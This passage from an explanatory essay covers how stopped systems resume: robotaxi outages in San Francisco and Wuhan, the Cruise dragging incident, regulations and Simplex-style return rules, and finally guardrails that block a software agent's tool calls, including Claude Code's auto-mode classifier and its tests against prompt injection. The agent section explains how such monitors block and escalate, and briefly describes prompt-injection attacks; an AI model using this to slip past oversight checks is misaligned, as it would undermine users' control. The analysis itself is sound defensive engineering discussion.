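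Waiting can also drain a robotaxi's battery until the car can't move. Some Waymo cars apparently ran out of battery and stopped in the road during the hours of gridlock after San Francisco's fireworks on 4 July 2026, according to *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* (Trock, 2026).

### More than 100 cars in Wuhan

At 8:57 p.m. on 31 March 2026, Apollo Go robotaxis, run by the Chinese internet company Baidu, began stopping on main roads and elevated expressways in Wuhan, according to TechNode. Police said more than 100 cars had stopped and blamed a "system malfunction" without explaining it, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China’s Wuhan*.

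The passengers could open the doors, but getting out was dangerous in the middle lane of an elevated ring road. Some called the police because they were afraid to step into the traffic, according to The Standard's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say*. The longest waits lasted nearly two hours. TechNode reports that SOS buttons failed and the customer hotline was busy, although at least one passenger got through. Police recorded no injuries. TechNode also reports several rear-end collisions, while a later news-agency report says there were no accidents. Videos of cars being hit from behind make that hard to believe.

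*Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026) gives the most useful account from inside a car. Lu Guanggu's robotaxi stopped on the elevated part of the Third Ring Road, and a trip that should have taken about 20 minutes took almost two hours. The app showed the trip as active throughout. After half an hour, an automated voice message gave a "network issue" as the cause. Lu said the car left the main carriageway only after the SOS system responded. If he is right, at least one of the cars could still drive and was waiting for something other than a repair.

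### An explanation that nobody has confirmed

The usual but unconfirmed explanation for the outage is that the cars lost contact with Baidu's computers and carried out a "safe stop". TechNode attributes this explanation to unnamed analysts, who also considered a software flaw. Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, told Wang that a communication failure was more likely than a fault in the driving software because so many cars had stopped at once. iFeng's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026) states the lost connection as fact but cites no source.

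The evidence about the cause is mixed. The voice message in Lu's car and a customer-service agent both mentioned the network, but a screen in another car displayed a fault in the driving system. The simultaneous stops suggest a shared cause, which could be a lost connection, a bad software update or a wrong command from the company's servers. These would all look much the same to passengers.

The city's transport bureau said on 2 April that it would publish the findings of its investigation. The Straits Times' *China resumes issuing robotaxi licences after long freeze* (2026) reported that, as of late July, neither Baidu nor the government had disclosed the cause. FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) reported in September that Baidu had still not disclosed the cause or what it had changed.

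If the conjecture is correct, the design had a serious weakness, because the failure that stopped the cars also cut the connection a remote operator needed to release them. Spacecraft engineers use a command-loss timer to prepare for the same problem. A car with working cameras and brakes could have pulled over using its own sensors. Losing a connection is not dangerous in itself, so a stop in the fast lane would have been a false trigger, a bad response, or both.

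China's planned rules address this weakness, whether or not it caused the outage. The approval draft of a mandatory national standard, completed on 16 June 2026, requires an automated car's on-board system to handle the situation when communication is unstable or remote assistance fails. According to iFeng, a manufacturer may not leave the problem to remote staff.

### Two hours for the passengers, months for the service

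Three Chinese government bodies, including the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, met officials from cities with robotaxis and demanded a full safety review, according to Infobae's *China vuelve a conceder permisos para 'robotaxis' tras incidente en Wuhan* (2026). In April they also suspended new licences for driverless vehicles. Bloomberg's *China Suspends Autonomous Driving Permits After Baidu Outage* (2026) reports that the suspension also affected Baidu's competitors Pony AI and WeRide. Companies could not add cars to their fleets, start new trials or expand to new cities.

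The review ended in late June, and some cities gradually resumed issuing permits. One of the first went to Momenta, for trials in Shenzhen. In Wuhan, residents saw Apollo Go cars on the road from early July, some with safety drivers. In August people could again order rides in a few outer districts, where the traffic is lighter, though customers in one of them found that no car came. At the end of November, nearly eight months after the outage, Huxiu's *武汉Robotaxi模式能否走向全国* (2026) reported that the cars were undergoing road tests in one district to prepare for a commercial return in stages.

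Recovery time therefore depends heavily on what has to recover. Passengers were out of the cars and the roads were clear by the early hours of 1 April. The licence freeze lasted about three months, and Wuhan's service took far longer to recover. Calculating lost time from the duration of a stop leaves out these longer delays. By that formula, a failure that stops 100 cars for two hours loses 200 car-hours, whereas taking the same cars out of service for four months loses about 290,000.

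A staged return in quiet districts is a reasonable precaution because it limits the harm if the fault comes back, but it can reveal only faults that occur under those conditions. If the fault affects a whole fleet at once, a few cars running normally in a suburb are weak evidence that Baidu has fixed it. Without a published cause, outsiders can't tell whether the regulators required a repair or only a completed review.

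### A Cruise car that moved again

Zhu criticised the Wuhan cars for stopping in a traffic lane instead of pulling over to the roadside. In San Francisco on 2 October 2023, a car belonging to Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, did pull over after stopping, but a woman was underneath it. A human driver had hit her and thrown her into the Cruise car's path. The Cruise car braked, ran into her and stopped, then drove on towards the kerb and dragged her 20 feet (6 metres). Gioino (2026) also gives this distance in *萝卜快跑”大规模故障后,自动驾驶牌照被曝暂停发放*.

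Cruise commissioned the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate, and the engineering consultancy Exponent analysed the car's data. Their report, published in January 2024, found that the car moved again because its software mistook the impact for a collision with the car's side and tried to clear the lane, as it was designed to do after such a collision. A camera on the car's left side captured the woman's legs, but the software did not classify or track them as part of a person. The car reached nearly 8 miles per hour before its final stop. Exponent judged that an attentive human driver would have noticed an impact and would not have driven on without finding out what had happened.

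The first stop was correctly triggered. The error was in the exit condition, which let the car leave the stop because of one wrong classification, without a second check or confirmation from a person. Pulling over is normally a sensible minimal risk manoeuvre, an automatic stop in the safest place available. But after a crash, the car must first check that nobody is under or against it, and its sensors were poorly placed to detect that. Light curtains have the same blind spot, which is why many factory robots require a manual reset.

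Cruise recalled the software in 950 cars in November 2023 and updated it so that a car stays where it is after a crash of this kind. Cruise estimated that, with the old software, a similar collision with a risk of serious injury might have happened once in 10 million to 100 million miles. By the rule of thumb for trials without a failure, a company would need about 30 million miles with no such crash to support a claim of fewer than one in 10 million. Because ordinary driving would so rarely expose the fault, engineers have to stage this kind of crash with a dummy or in simulation.

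Under the new rule, a car that stays still after every collision will sometimes block a lane over a scraped mirror, and the cars behind may run into it. That risk seems acceptable after a collision, when moving wrongly can do such severe harm. But staying still would be a poor response to a dark traffic light or a lost connection, when nothing has touched the car and its sensors still give a good view of the road. The criticism of Wuhan and the lesson from Cruise are therefore compatible, provided the software can distinguish a collision from a communication failure and treats any doubtful case as a collision.

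California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023, partly because the department believed the company had misrepresented safety information. Cruise never resumed its driverless passenger service, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

### What the rules require before a car moves off

UN Regulation No. 157 has the clearest rule, but it applies to cars with a driver. It covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways while the driver does something else. The system warns the driver when they need to take over. If they haven't responded after at least ten seconds, it may begin a minimal risk manoeuvre and bring the car to a standstill with its hazard lights on. The car must not move away again without manual input, and the system stays unavailable until the next time the driver starts the car.

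The design is a latch with a manual reset. The driver, who resets it, is in the car and can look around, so a false trigger delays them by perhaps a minute. A robotaxi has no driver, so the same rule would mean sending someone to every stopped car. Most of San Francisco's 1,593 stops lasted minutes and would have lasted much longer under that rule.

The European Union's 2022 rules for fully automated vehicles give a stopped vehicle more ways to resume driving. After a minimal risk manoeuvre, the vehicle may leave its stop only once its own system, or an operator on board or at a distance, has confirmed that the cause is gone. This is sensible, but the rules don't require the check to use independent evidence. Whatever made a system misread its surroundings can also make it pass its own check, as happened with MCAS each time it reset.

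Germany's 2021 law on autonomous driving gives both the car and a remote person a veto. When a car can't continue by itself, it sends a technical supervisor a proposed manoeuvre and the data needed to assess it. The supervisor may approve the manoeuvre, but the car must refuse an instruction that would endanger people. Under this system, a person would have assessed the Cruise car's manoeuvre before it moved. But a car can also get stuck if the supervisor or the car rejects every option. Smith raised the possibility that in San Francisco the remote agents had answered and the cars had rejected all their suggestions, though Waymo's account doesn't mention this.

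The UN has also drafted a broader regulation that includes driverless vehicles. It relies mainly on the safety case, a documented argument by the manufacturer that its system is safe enough. The manufacturer would presumably have to include in that argument its rule for when a stopped vehicle may move again. This would allow a different rule for each kind of trigger, but the result would depend on how closely the authorities examine the argument.

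California has concentrated on how quickly a company can clear its cars from an emergency. Under AB 1777, a state law that took effect in July 2026, emergency services can mark off an area electronically, and the company must direct its cars to leave or avoid it within two minutes. The law had passed before the blackout, and San Francisco's officials told Waymo at the March hearing that they expected it to comply. The deadline applies only to the company's instruction, and a car waiting behind 200 others for permission to cross a junction may still be there long afterwards. How quickly the area clears therefore also depends on the length of the queue, which a company can find out in advance only by triggering requests from many cars at once in a test.

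The CPUC is also considering how companies should regain suspended permits. One proposal would let its staff restore some permits after the Department of Motor Vehicles has restored its own and the company has shown how it solved the problem. Waymo supports giving staff this power and wants it to cover driverless service too, unless unusual circumstances call for a decision by the commissioners. The requirement would give the regulator specific evidence of the fix to examine, which the public still lacks for Wuhan.

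## Control systems that hand control back to the main controller

A remote operator needs at least a few seconds to release a stopped robotaxi, but a drone flying between buildings may have to switch to a safer controller and back several times a minute, so software has to decide when to switch in each direction. Many such systems use the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s. Engineers can prove that a Simplex system never enters a dangerous state. That proof doesn't show that the system ever resumes its task, and some designs include no proof that it will.

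### The main controller, the backup and the switch

The main controller, which may be a neural network, does the job well, but nobody has verified that it is safe. The backup controller is simpler and usually slower, and its designers have proved that it keeps the system safe. A verified switch checks many times a second whether the main controller can stay in control.

The proof for the backup holds only if the backup takes over early enough. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour, which hasn't hit anything but can no longer stop in time. The recoverable set contains the states from which the backup can keep the system safe from then on. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this set with a rover whose backup brakes. At speed v and deceleration a, the rover needs a distance of v²/(2a) to stop, so it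 is in the recoverable set if the nearest obstacle is farther away than that.

More formally, let f(s, u) be the state that follows state s after command u, and let b(s) be the backup's command in state s. The recoverable set R is the largest set that contains no unsafe state and in which f(s, b(s)) is in R whenever s is. The rule for switching to the backup is then:

if f(s, u) is not in R for the main controller's command u, the backup takes over.

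The switch can test this by simulating one control period or by computing every state the system could reach in that period. It can also fire a little before the system reaches the edge of R.

The rule for switching back must not return control to the main controller in a state where the switch would immediately have to take it away again. This is the one safety condition the rule has to meet, and a rule that never returns control also meets it.

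### From a permanent switch to a return rule

In the original Simplex design, once the backup controller took over, the main controller stayed off until a person re-enabled it. This is a latch with a manual reset, like the one on a factory light curtain. If a delivery robot had nobody nearby to reset it, one false trigger could end the mission. Phan and colleagues describe the backup in the traditional approach as keeping control permanently, and they found little earlier work on switching back.

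The Neural Simplex Architecture has two alternative rules for returning control automatically. The switch can simulate the main controller for a set number of control periods and return control if it would not have to intervene in that time, or it can wait until the system is a set distance from the states in which it would intervene. Both rules are forms of hysteresis, and their exact settings made little difference in the experiments.

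The design also retrains the main controller, a neural network, while the backup is in charge. The network keeps proposing commands, which the system simulates but doesn't carry out. A learning algorithm penalises any command that would have triggered the switch to the backup, so the network is less likely to repeat its mistake when it regains control.

Phan and colleagues tested this in simulation on a small rover with 32 distance sensors and a top speed of 0.8 m/s. At full speed, the switch fires if the nearest obstacle would be less than 0.41 metres away after the next control period. The main controller regains control at 0.81 metres. The backup brakes to a stop, turns the rover to a random safe heading and drives on, so the rover gets repeated chances to reach open ground.

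The backup took over in 456 of 10,000 runs and drove for an average of about 16 seconds in those runs. In later tests without the backup, from 1,000 starting points, the retrained network would have triggered the switch in 8 runs, down from 100 before retraining, and reached the target in 970, up from 865.

The results were less encouraging partway through retraining, after 20,000 updates. The number of runs that would have fired the switch had fallen to 79, but the number that ran out of time without firing it or reaching the target had risen from 35 to 49. A rover can satisfy the safety proof by avoiding collisions for 50 seconds, even if it never reaches the target.

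The other main experiment simulated an artificial pancreas, which delivers insulin to people with type 1 diabetes. Too much insulin makes blood sugar dangerously low, and the controller can't take insulin back, so the backup turns off the pump. The researchers deliberately undertrained the network. The switch fired in 250 of the first 400 runs and in none of the remaining 9,600. In a separate test with 1,000 starting points, the original network led to an unrecoverable state every time and the retrained one never did.

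The artificial pancreas is also an example of how narrow a safety proof can be. Blood sugar should stay between 4 and 11 mmol/L, but the recoverable set accounts only for the lower limit. If the backup kept control permanently, the system would still be safe by this definition, but the patient would receive no insulin, which is life-threatening in type 1 diabetes.

Retraining helps if the main controller made the mistake. If a faulty sensor triggered the switch, the algorithm would penalise the network for a correct command and might teach it to avoid something that isn't there.

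The way engineers train the main controller also affects how often it loses control. Phan and colleagues trained networks to control a simulated pendulum. Some trained with a filter that replaced every dangerous command with a safe one, and they learned only from the replacements. In all 1,000 test runs, these networks produced a command that needed intervention, on average after about 15 of 500 control periods. Networks that had been penalized for their dangerous commands produced no commands that needed intervention.

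### A car and a phantom obstacle

A car drives at 10 m/s and can brake at 5 m/s². Every 0.1 seconds its switch checks the distance to the nearest reported obstacle, and it keeps a margin of 2 metres. At speed v, the backup takes over when that distance falls to

v²/(2 × 5) + 0.1v + 2.

The switch fires when the distance to the reported obstacle falls to the braking distance plus the distance covered before the next check plus the margin. At 10 m/s these are 10, 1 and 2 metres, so the switch fires at 13 metres. The backup brakes at once, and the car stops 3 metres short of the reported obstacle, which is a false detection, perhaps caused by a radar reflection from a metal sign.

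If the phantom obstacle disappears after one second, the car is still moving at 5 m/s. The main controller then takes over again, and if the car accelerates at 2 m/s², the false alarm delays it by less than a second.

If the phantom obstacle remains, the outcome depends on the rule for returning control. Suppose the switch waits until the backup has stopped the car, then applies the same formula. At standstill the formula requires only the 2-metre margin, and the phantom is 3 metres away, so control returns to the main controller. If the switch applied the formula during braking, control would return after 0.1 seconds, when the car had slowed to 9.5 m/s, needed 11.98 metres and had 12.03 metres available. The car would then brake in jerks all the way.

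The main controller accelerates to about 1.6 m/s before the switch fires again, and the car stops about 2.1 metres from the phantom. It then creeps forward, brakes again and stops about 2 metres away, where the formula no longer allows it to move. But real distance readings fluctuate by a few centimetres, so the car may keep lurching.

Requiring 15 metres of clear road before the main controller regains control could stop a car from switching back and forth between its main and backup controllers. But if the car has stopped 3 metres from a falsely detected obstacle and the backup can only brake, the distance never changes and the main controller never regains control.

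A backup controller that can move the vehicle, like the rover's, can recover from a false alarm by driving away from the phantom obstacle, but only if the phantom stays where it is as the vehicle moves. If one of the rover's 32 sensors sticks at 0.6 metres, that reading is too high to trigger the switch to the backup, so the main controller drives normally. When a real obstacle then triggers the switch, the backup steers clear of it, but the main controller regains control only when the lowest of the 32 readings reaches 0.81 metres. The stuck sensor prevents that, so the backup stays in control whichever way the rover turns.

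Safety proofs usually assume that such faults do not occur. Abdi, Mancuso and colleagues (2017) explicitly assume in *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* that faults do not alter sensor readings. A phantom obstacle breaks this assumption. It prevents the car from continuing but does not make a collision with the reported obstacle more likely.

In Abdi and colleagues' system, the backup controller issues its command before the main controller does in every control period, and the switch replaces that command only if the main controller's is safe. The main controller therefore gets control for one period at a time. They designed the system to recover from software crashes by restarting the whole computer and reloading its software from read-only memory. A restart could clear a phantom that exists only in the computer's memory, such as an outdated map entry, but not one that a sensor keeps reporting.

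### A minimum time in the backup

Besides limiting flapping, a dwell time helps keep the system stable, because rapid switching between two controllers can make a system unstable even if each is stable by itself.

In *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2025) calculated a dwell time for a delivery robot that must stay within 1 metre of its planned path. They simulated the backup controller from 11,907 starting states on 100 random paths each. They set the dwell time to 12.45 seconds, the slowest return to the path from any state they accepted as safe for a takeover. Control returns to the main controller after the dwell time if the robot's predicted state is also safe.

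On a square track with sharp corners, the robot averaged 0.730 m/s with the main controller alone but strayed up to 1.375 metres from the path. With the switch and the backup, it stayed within 0.708 metres but averaged only 0.492 m/s, barely faster than the 0.490 m/s it averaged with the backup alone. The researchers attribute this loss of speed partly to the long dwell time.

The dwell time sets a minimum wait before control returns to the main controller, but no maximum. With the phantom obstacle, a car under this rule would lurch forward about every 12 seconds, or not at all. The delivery robot's backup continues along the path at up to 0.5 m/s, so if control never returned, the parcel would still arrive, but late. A proof that control will return is less important when the restricted state allows useful work.

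The safety analysis predicted that the robot would stray at most 0.681 metres under the backup, but it strayed 0.936 metres when the main controller was deliberately undertrained. The sharp corners produced situations that the simulations had not covered.

### Returning from a certified region

In a later design, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, replaced the fixed wait with a test of the robot's state. They first identified a small region around the path in which the backup provably converges to the path. They then computed the states from which the backup reaches this region within 3.5 seconds without straying more than 1 metre. Control returns when

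V ≤ αc,

where V measures how far the robot is off its position and heading, c marks the edge of the region, and α is a hysteresis factor of at most 1.

This proof covers return as well as safety, since it limits how long the backup needs to bring the robot to a state where control can go back, but it depends on the mathematical model of the robot. Even in simulations of that model, the backup stayed in control for as long as 4.45 seconds, perhaps because when α is below 1, control returns only once the robot is some way inside the region.

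The real robot departed further from the model. When the switch looked only 0.05 seconds ahead, the robot broke the 1-metre limit with every backup setting. When the switch looked 0.75 seconds ahead, the robot always stayed within the limit. With a single backup and the 0.75-second look-ahead, the average time in backup was 2 to 3 seconds in five of six tests and 12.7 seconds in the sixth, on the tightest curve. In a test with a shorter look-ahead, one intervention lasted 62.6 seconds.

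In one false trigger, the path planner redrew the route, which made the path appear to bend abruptly, and the switch fired for a single control period of 0.05 seconds. A fixed dwell time like the one in the 2025 design would have kept the robot in backup for more than 12 seconds. In street tests with a neural network as the main controller, the robot needed about one intervention per run, not counting those at the start and end of the route, and the longest lasted 1.05 seconds.

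These results are good evidence that a state test can return control faster than a fixed wait, but weaker evidence about phantoms, because the injected faults reversed the main controller's steering rather than corrupting the sensors.

### Return as a requirement

In *SOTER*, a programming framework for robots (Desai, Ghosh and colleagues, 2018), the backup controller must keep a drone inside a safe region and also bring it to a stricter "safer" region, where control returns to the main controller. According to Phan and colleagues, the return rule checks that the drone will stay safe for the next two control periods whatever any controller does. This makes it more cautious than a rule that simulates the actual main controller.

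A backup that only brakes does not meet the requirement if braking can leave the drone outside the stricter region. The requirement also depends on accurate estimates of the drone's position and speed, and Desai and colleagues assumed fixed, known obstacles and no wind. If a phantom obstacle follows the drone, the drone may be unable to reach the stricter region.

SOTER puts separate switches around the route planner, the flight controller and battery management. *SOTER on ROS* (2020), a later version for a widely used robot operating system, contrasts this with frameworks that put a single switch around everything. With separate switches, a false trigger in the planner need not disable the flight controller. A false battery trigger is harder to recover from, because a drone that has landed due to a false low reading can't correct the reading by staying on the ground.

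Auto GCAS, the F-16's ground-collision avoidance system, also has an explicit rule for handing back control. Hobbs and colleagues list its requirements in order of priority: do no harm, do not interfere, prevent collisions. The system must end its pull-up as soon as it determines that the aircraft will clear the ground, and the pilot can interrupt it at any time. If the system has the wrong position and calculates that a mountain is ahead when there is none, the pilot can see the error by looking out of the window and interrupt the pull-up.

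### Checking every command

A verified backup controller is hard to build for a complicated system. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) describes a design that needs no verified backup because it checks commands as the system runs. In each control period, the main controller proposes a command and the backup adds a plan for what would follow, such as pulling over and stopping. The switch simulates the whole sequence. If the sequence is safe indefinitely, the switch stores it and carries out its first command. Otherwise, the system continues with the last stored plan.

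The main controller gets control back as soon as a new proposal passes the check. The same rule handles false triggers caused by a slow computer. If the check doesn't finish in time, the system follows its stored plan until checks finish in time again.

Mehmood and colleagues prove safety and what they call transparency separately. Safety requires only that the switch never accept a dangerous plan, which they note is trivial to achieve by rejecting every plan. Transparency means that the system carries out the main controller's command at every step. It holds if that command always leaves a safe way to continue, the backup finds a safe plan whenever one exists, and the switch accepts every safe plan. These conditions are demanding. A persistent phantom obstacle in the car's lane breaks the first one because, according to the car's data, driving on would end in a collision.

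In one simulation, 12 robots crossed a circle to reach the opposite side. The switch rejected the proposed commands ten times, but all the robots arrived without a collision. In another, 15 F-16s crossed a circle 90,000 feet wide and stayed at least 1,500.5 feet apart, with a required minimum of 1,500. Before the first accepted proposal, the aircraft's stored plan was to fly in clockwise circles forever, which is provably free of collisions but would never get them to their destinations.

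### Shields with a deadline

A shield is a program that monitors a system's commands and replaces any that would break a rule. In 2015 Roderick Bloem, Bettina Könighofer and colleagues published a method for building shields that must hand control back within k steps of an error. The method treats the problem as a game in which the shield must meet the deadline whatever its surroundings do. If no shield can meet it, the designer learns this before anyone uses the system.

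For example, a faulty lift controller may command the doors to open between floors. A shield can keep them closed until the lift reaches the next floor and then let the controller's commands through again. If the next floor can be up to four steps away, a shield with k = 4 exists, but one with k = 2 doesn't.

The deadline applies to a single error. If the controller makes another within the k steps, the count restarts. With a persistent phantom, every command to drive on looks like a new error, so even a shield with a deadline can hold the car indefinitely. The method also needs a finite list of states and actions. Because a car's speed and position vary continuously, its designers have to use a simplified model, and the deadline may not hold if that model is inaccurate.

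### Filters that bring a robot to a standstill

A control barrier function assigns each state a number h that is positive in the recoverable set and zero at its edge. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (Mehmood, Stoller and colleagues, 2020) uses this function to decide when each robot in a group should switch controllers. If h can fall by at most λ in one control period, the backup takes over when h drops below λ, and the main controller resumes when h exceeds mλ. The backup then can't take over again for at least m periods. Each robot switches independently, so a false trigger on one doesn't put the whole group under backup control.

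Barrier functions can also replace the switch altogether. A safety filter changes the main controller's command as little as possible, subject to

dh/dt ≥ −α(h),

where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. The closer the system is to the edge, the more slowly it may approach it. There is no separate restricted state to leave, because commands pass unchanged whenever they satisfy the condition. For a phantom that vanishes, this is about the best behaviour one could want.

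The filter can also stop a robot permanently, even when all its sensors work. Suppose a robot is heading at 1 m/s for a target directly behind a round pillar with a radius of 1 metre. Let d be the robot's distance from the pillar's centre in metres, h = d² − 1 and α(h) = h. The filter then limits the approach speed to (d² − 1)/(2d), which is 0.75 m/s at 2 metres from the centre and about 0.1 m/s at 1.1 metres. The smallest permissible change to the robot's command is to reduce its speed without changing its direction, so the robot comes to rest in front of the pillar.

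A slight sideways push usually frees a robot stuck in front of a round pillar, but a robot facing a flat wall can stay stuck. Matheus Reis, Pedro Aguiar and Paulo Tabuada showed in 2020 that some common barrier-function controllers create resting points like this, where the system settles if it starts nearby. Two robots that meet head-on in a narrow corridor can block each other in the same way.

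Blending the two controllers' commands can cause a similar deadlock. If the main controller commands 1 m/s forwards and the backup commands 1 m/s backwards, the robot stays still when the two are mixed equally. Jäger and colleagues (2026) mention this cancellation and note that a filter may also find no permissible command if its constraints conflict or the motors are too weak.

They also criticise filters for making commands flicker near the edge of the safe region, whereas Hobbs and colleagues say filters eliminate this flicker. Both claims are probably right. An ideal filter varies its commands smoothly, but a real one has noisy sensors and works in discrete steps, which can make its commands flicker.

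### What the proofs cover

| Design | Safety holds if | Guarantee about return |
|---|---|---|
| Original Simplex | The backup and the switch are correct | None. A person re-enables the main controller |
| Neural Simplex | The same, and the system knows its full state | Control doesn't bounce straight back to the backup |
| Fixed dwell time | The analysis covers the real conditions | An earliest time, but no latest |
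| Certified region (2026) | The model matches the robot | The backup reaches the region within 3.5 seconds |
| SOTER | The backup is correct and position estimates are accurate | The backup brings the system to where control can return |
| Black-box Simplex | The switch accepts only safe plans | The main controller is in charge whenever its commands are safe, if backup and switch are ideal |
| Shield with a deadline | The finite model is correct | Control returns within k steps, unless there is a new error |
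| Barrier-function filter | A permissible command always exists | None. The robot may stand still forever |

Proving that a Simplex system is safe does not prove that its main controller will ever regain control. If the backup can keep the system safe indefinitely, the safety proof still holds when the switch is changed so that it never gives control back. Phan and colleagues emphasise that the choice of return rule does not affect safety, provided that control never returns in a state where the switch would have to fire.

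This independence also lets an engineer add a remedy for deadlock, such as a sideways nudge, a right-of-way rule for corridors or a new route planner, without verifying it, because its commands still have to pass the same filter or switch. Trying out such remedies therefore takes much less work than changing the backup.

A deadline for returning control to the main controller can itself be a safety requirement. A car can break the rule "the car must not stand in a traffic lane for more than 30 seconds" at a definite moment, just as it can break the rule "the car must not hit anything". Writing such deadlines down is a good idea, especially where standing still is dangerous, because a safety proof then has to cover the return of control as well.

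But somebody has to add the deadline, and the proof may then fail. It fails for the car with the 15-metre threshold, because a phantom obstacle that lasts a minute is a counterexample. The designers could discover this by checking the rule on a model before the car was on the road. They could then let the backup steer to the kerb, add a sensor that doesn't share the fault, or assume that no phantom lasts that long. The assumption would complete the proof, but a car whose radar kept reporting the metal sign would still be stuck.

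## Software agents blocked by a guardrail

In a software agent, a language model works through a task by issuing commands, known as tool calls, for example to read a file, run a test or send an email. A guardrail can check each call before it runs. If it blocks a harmless call, the agent can often finish the task in another way, whereas a car that keeps detecting a phantom obstacle may have no other road to take.

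After a block, the run can end, which loses the rest of the task, or the agent can try another way. The system can also remove some of the agent's permissions, so that it can still read files, for example, but not send anything. Or a person can decide what happens next. Many designs combine these responses. *Guardian Agent Bench* (Naik, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes guardrails, built at the software company Vectara, that tell the agent what is wrong with a call, such as a missing user ID, and let it try again. If the agent uses up its retries, the guardrail blocks the call permanently and alerts a person, who receives the full history of the attempts.

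Stopping a software agent rarely hurts anyone, unlike stopping a car in a traffic lane. Designers can therefore block an agent's calls on weaker evidence, though this can waste time and leave work unfinished. The main exception is a job that must not stop halfway, such as moving a company's records from one database to another.

### Auto mode in Claude Code

Claude Code is a programming agent from the AI company Anthropic. By default, it used to ask the user to approve every file change and shell command. In auto mode, a classifier checks the agent's tool calls instead and blocks any it flags as irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's systems. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that auto mode would be the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans from 14 August.

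After a block, Claude usually finds a safer way to proceed or asks the user for permission. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in one session, the user has to approve actions manually again. This limit works like a recloser's lockout, except that the user reviews the agent's next actions one at a time and doesn't have to travel to a site to do it.

The classifier often blocks harmless calls because it lacks context. By default it trusts only the folder the agent is working in and the online repositories linked to it, so it may block an upload to another of the company's repositories. Anthropic's configuration guide gives the user three remedies:

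- If the agent needs a destination throughout the task, the user can add it to a list of trusted places.
- If the user wants a command to run without review from now on, they can write a rule that allows it.
- If the user wants an action just once, they can say so in their next message and let Claude retry.

The third remedy requires a specific instruction. Asking Claude to "clean up the repo" doesn't authorise it to overwrite a project's shared history, but asking it to force-push a particular branch does. The user can also open a list of recent blocks and mark one for retry.

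All three remedies add information the classifier didn't have, so they are better than rerunning the same check. The first also removes the cause, so later calls to that destination are less likely to set off the same false trigger.

Anthropic designed the classifier never to approve certain actions, such as sending secrets to an outside address, even if the user asks for them. If the classifier wrongly puts a harmless action in this category, the user has to leave auto mode or run the command themselves.

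Claude Code also blocks a call when the classifier returns no usable answer, even though it hasn't classified the call as dangerous. The call doesn't appear in the list of recent blocks, so the user can't retry it from there. Blocking is still the safer default, because letting unchecked calls through would remove the protection whenever the classifier failed.

The configuration guide doesn't cover what happens if a session returns to manual approval when no user is present. A session that needs approval would have to either wait or end. The difference matters to companies such as Nuro, which develops self-driving technology and runs research agents overnight in auto mode. If a session hit the limit at 1 a.m. and waited for an engineer to arrive at 8, it would lose seven hours.

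### What the published error rates cover

Anthropic published three tests of how well auto mode stops dangerous actions. Two used attacks, including prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page or file that the agent reads.

| Test | Sample | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One dangerous command inserted into a coding session | 1,053 paid testers | Auto mode blocked 937 commands (89%), the testers 143 (13.6%) |
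| Synthetic attacks by Apollo Research, an AI safety company | Two sets of attacks, one of which Anthropic never saw | Auto mode missed 7%, down from 12% before improvements |
| Prompt injections by the testing company Trajectory Labs | 72 scenarios, each run 10 times | None of the 720 attempts succeeded |

The last result is weak evidence about the classifier, because only 0.09% of the attacks succeeded against the same models with no permission checks.

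None of these tests measures false blocks. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, published when the feature launched, warned that the feature might occasionally block harmless actions but gave no rate. The August article reports that about 10% of sessions at Gusto, a payroll company, had at least one block since mid-May, so at most about 10% had a false one. The share is lower if some of those sessions had only justified blocks.

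After three blocks, auto mode hands the decision to a person, but the paid testers in the experiment were much worse than the classifier at spotting danger. They stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts.

A user who gets a prompt after three blocks will probably do better than the testers did. Users see few prompts in auto mode, and they know that something has gone wrong. They also know what they wanted the agent to do, while the testers had less reason to care because they weren't working on their own projects. Users can therefore judge well whether a block was false, but they are less reliable at judging whether an unfamiliar command is dangerous.

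### Two false blocks in 500 calls

If the classifier wrongly blocks 0.4% of harmless calls, a session of 500 such calls has two false blocks on average. The 0.4% rate is an assumption, but it is similar to the 0.5% false positive rate that Naik and colleagues report for their own guardrails.

If the classifier's errors are independent, the chance that it gets three particular calls in a row wrong is 0.004³, or about 1 in 16 million. About one session in 31,000 would then return to manual approval.

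The errors are unlikely to be independent, because the agent often retries with a similar call and the classifier classifies it using much the same information. Let r be the probability that the classifier also blocks a retry. A false block is then followed by two more with probability r². If sessions have two initial false blocks on average, manual approval returns an average of 2r² times per session, and at least once in a fraction 1 − e^(−2r²) of sessions.

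| Chance that the classifier blocks a retry too | Returns to manual approval per session | Sessions with at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.08 | 8% |
| 50% | 0.5 | 39% |
| 90% | 1.6 | 80% |

At 50%, manual approval returns about once every two sessions, but only 39% of sessions are affected because some have more than one return. The classifier is equally accurate on first attempts in every row, so its false-block rate alone isn't enough to predict how often the agent will need a person.

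A longer session is more likely to reach the limit of twenty blocks. If the guardrail wrongly blocks 0.4% of calls, a session of 5,000 calls has 20 false blocks on average, even if they are independent and the agent gets past each one at once. A long overnight run could therefore stop and wait for a person just because of its length. Counting only the blocks in the last 1,000 calls, for instance, would avoid this.

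Because dangerous calls are rare, most of the blocks that a person reviews would be false. If 1 call in 10,000 is dangerous (another invented figure), only about 2% of the blocks are warranted. A user who sees that nearly every blocked command is harmless has good reason to start approving commands without reading them. Adding a trusted destination after the first false block therefore saves the user time and helps them stay attentive to later blocks.

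### Earning permissions back

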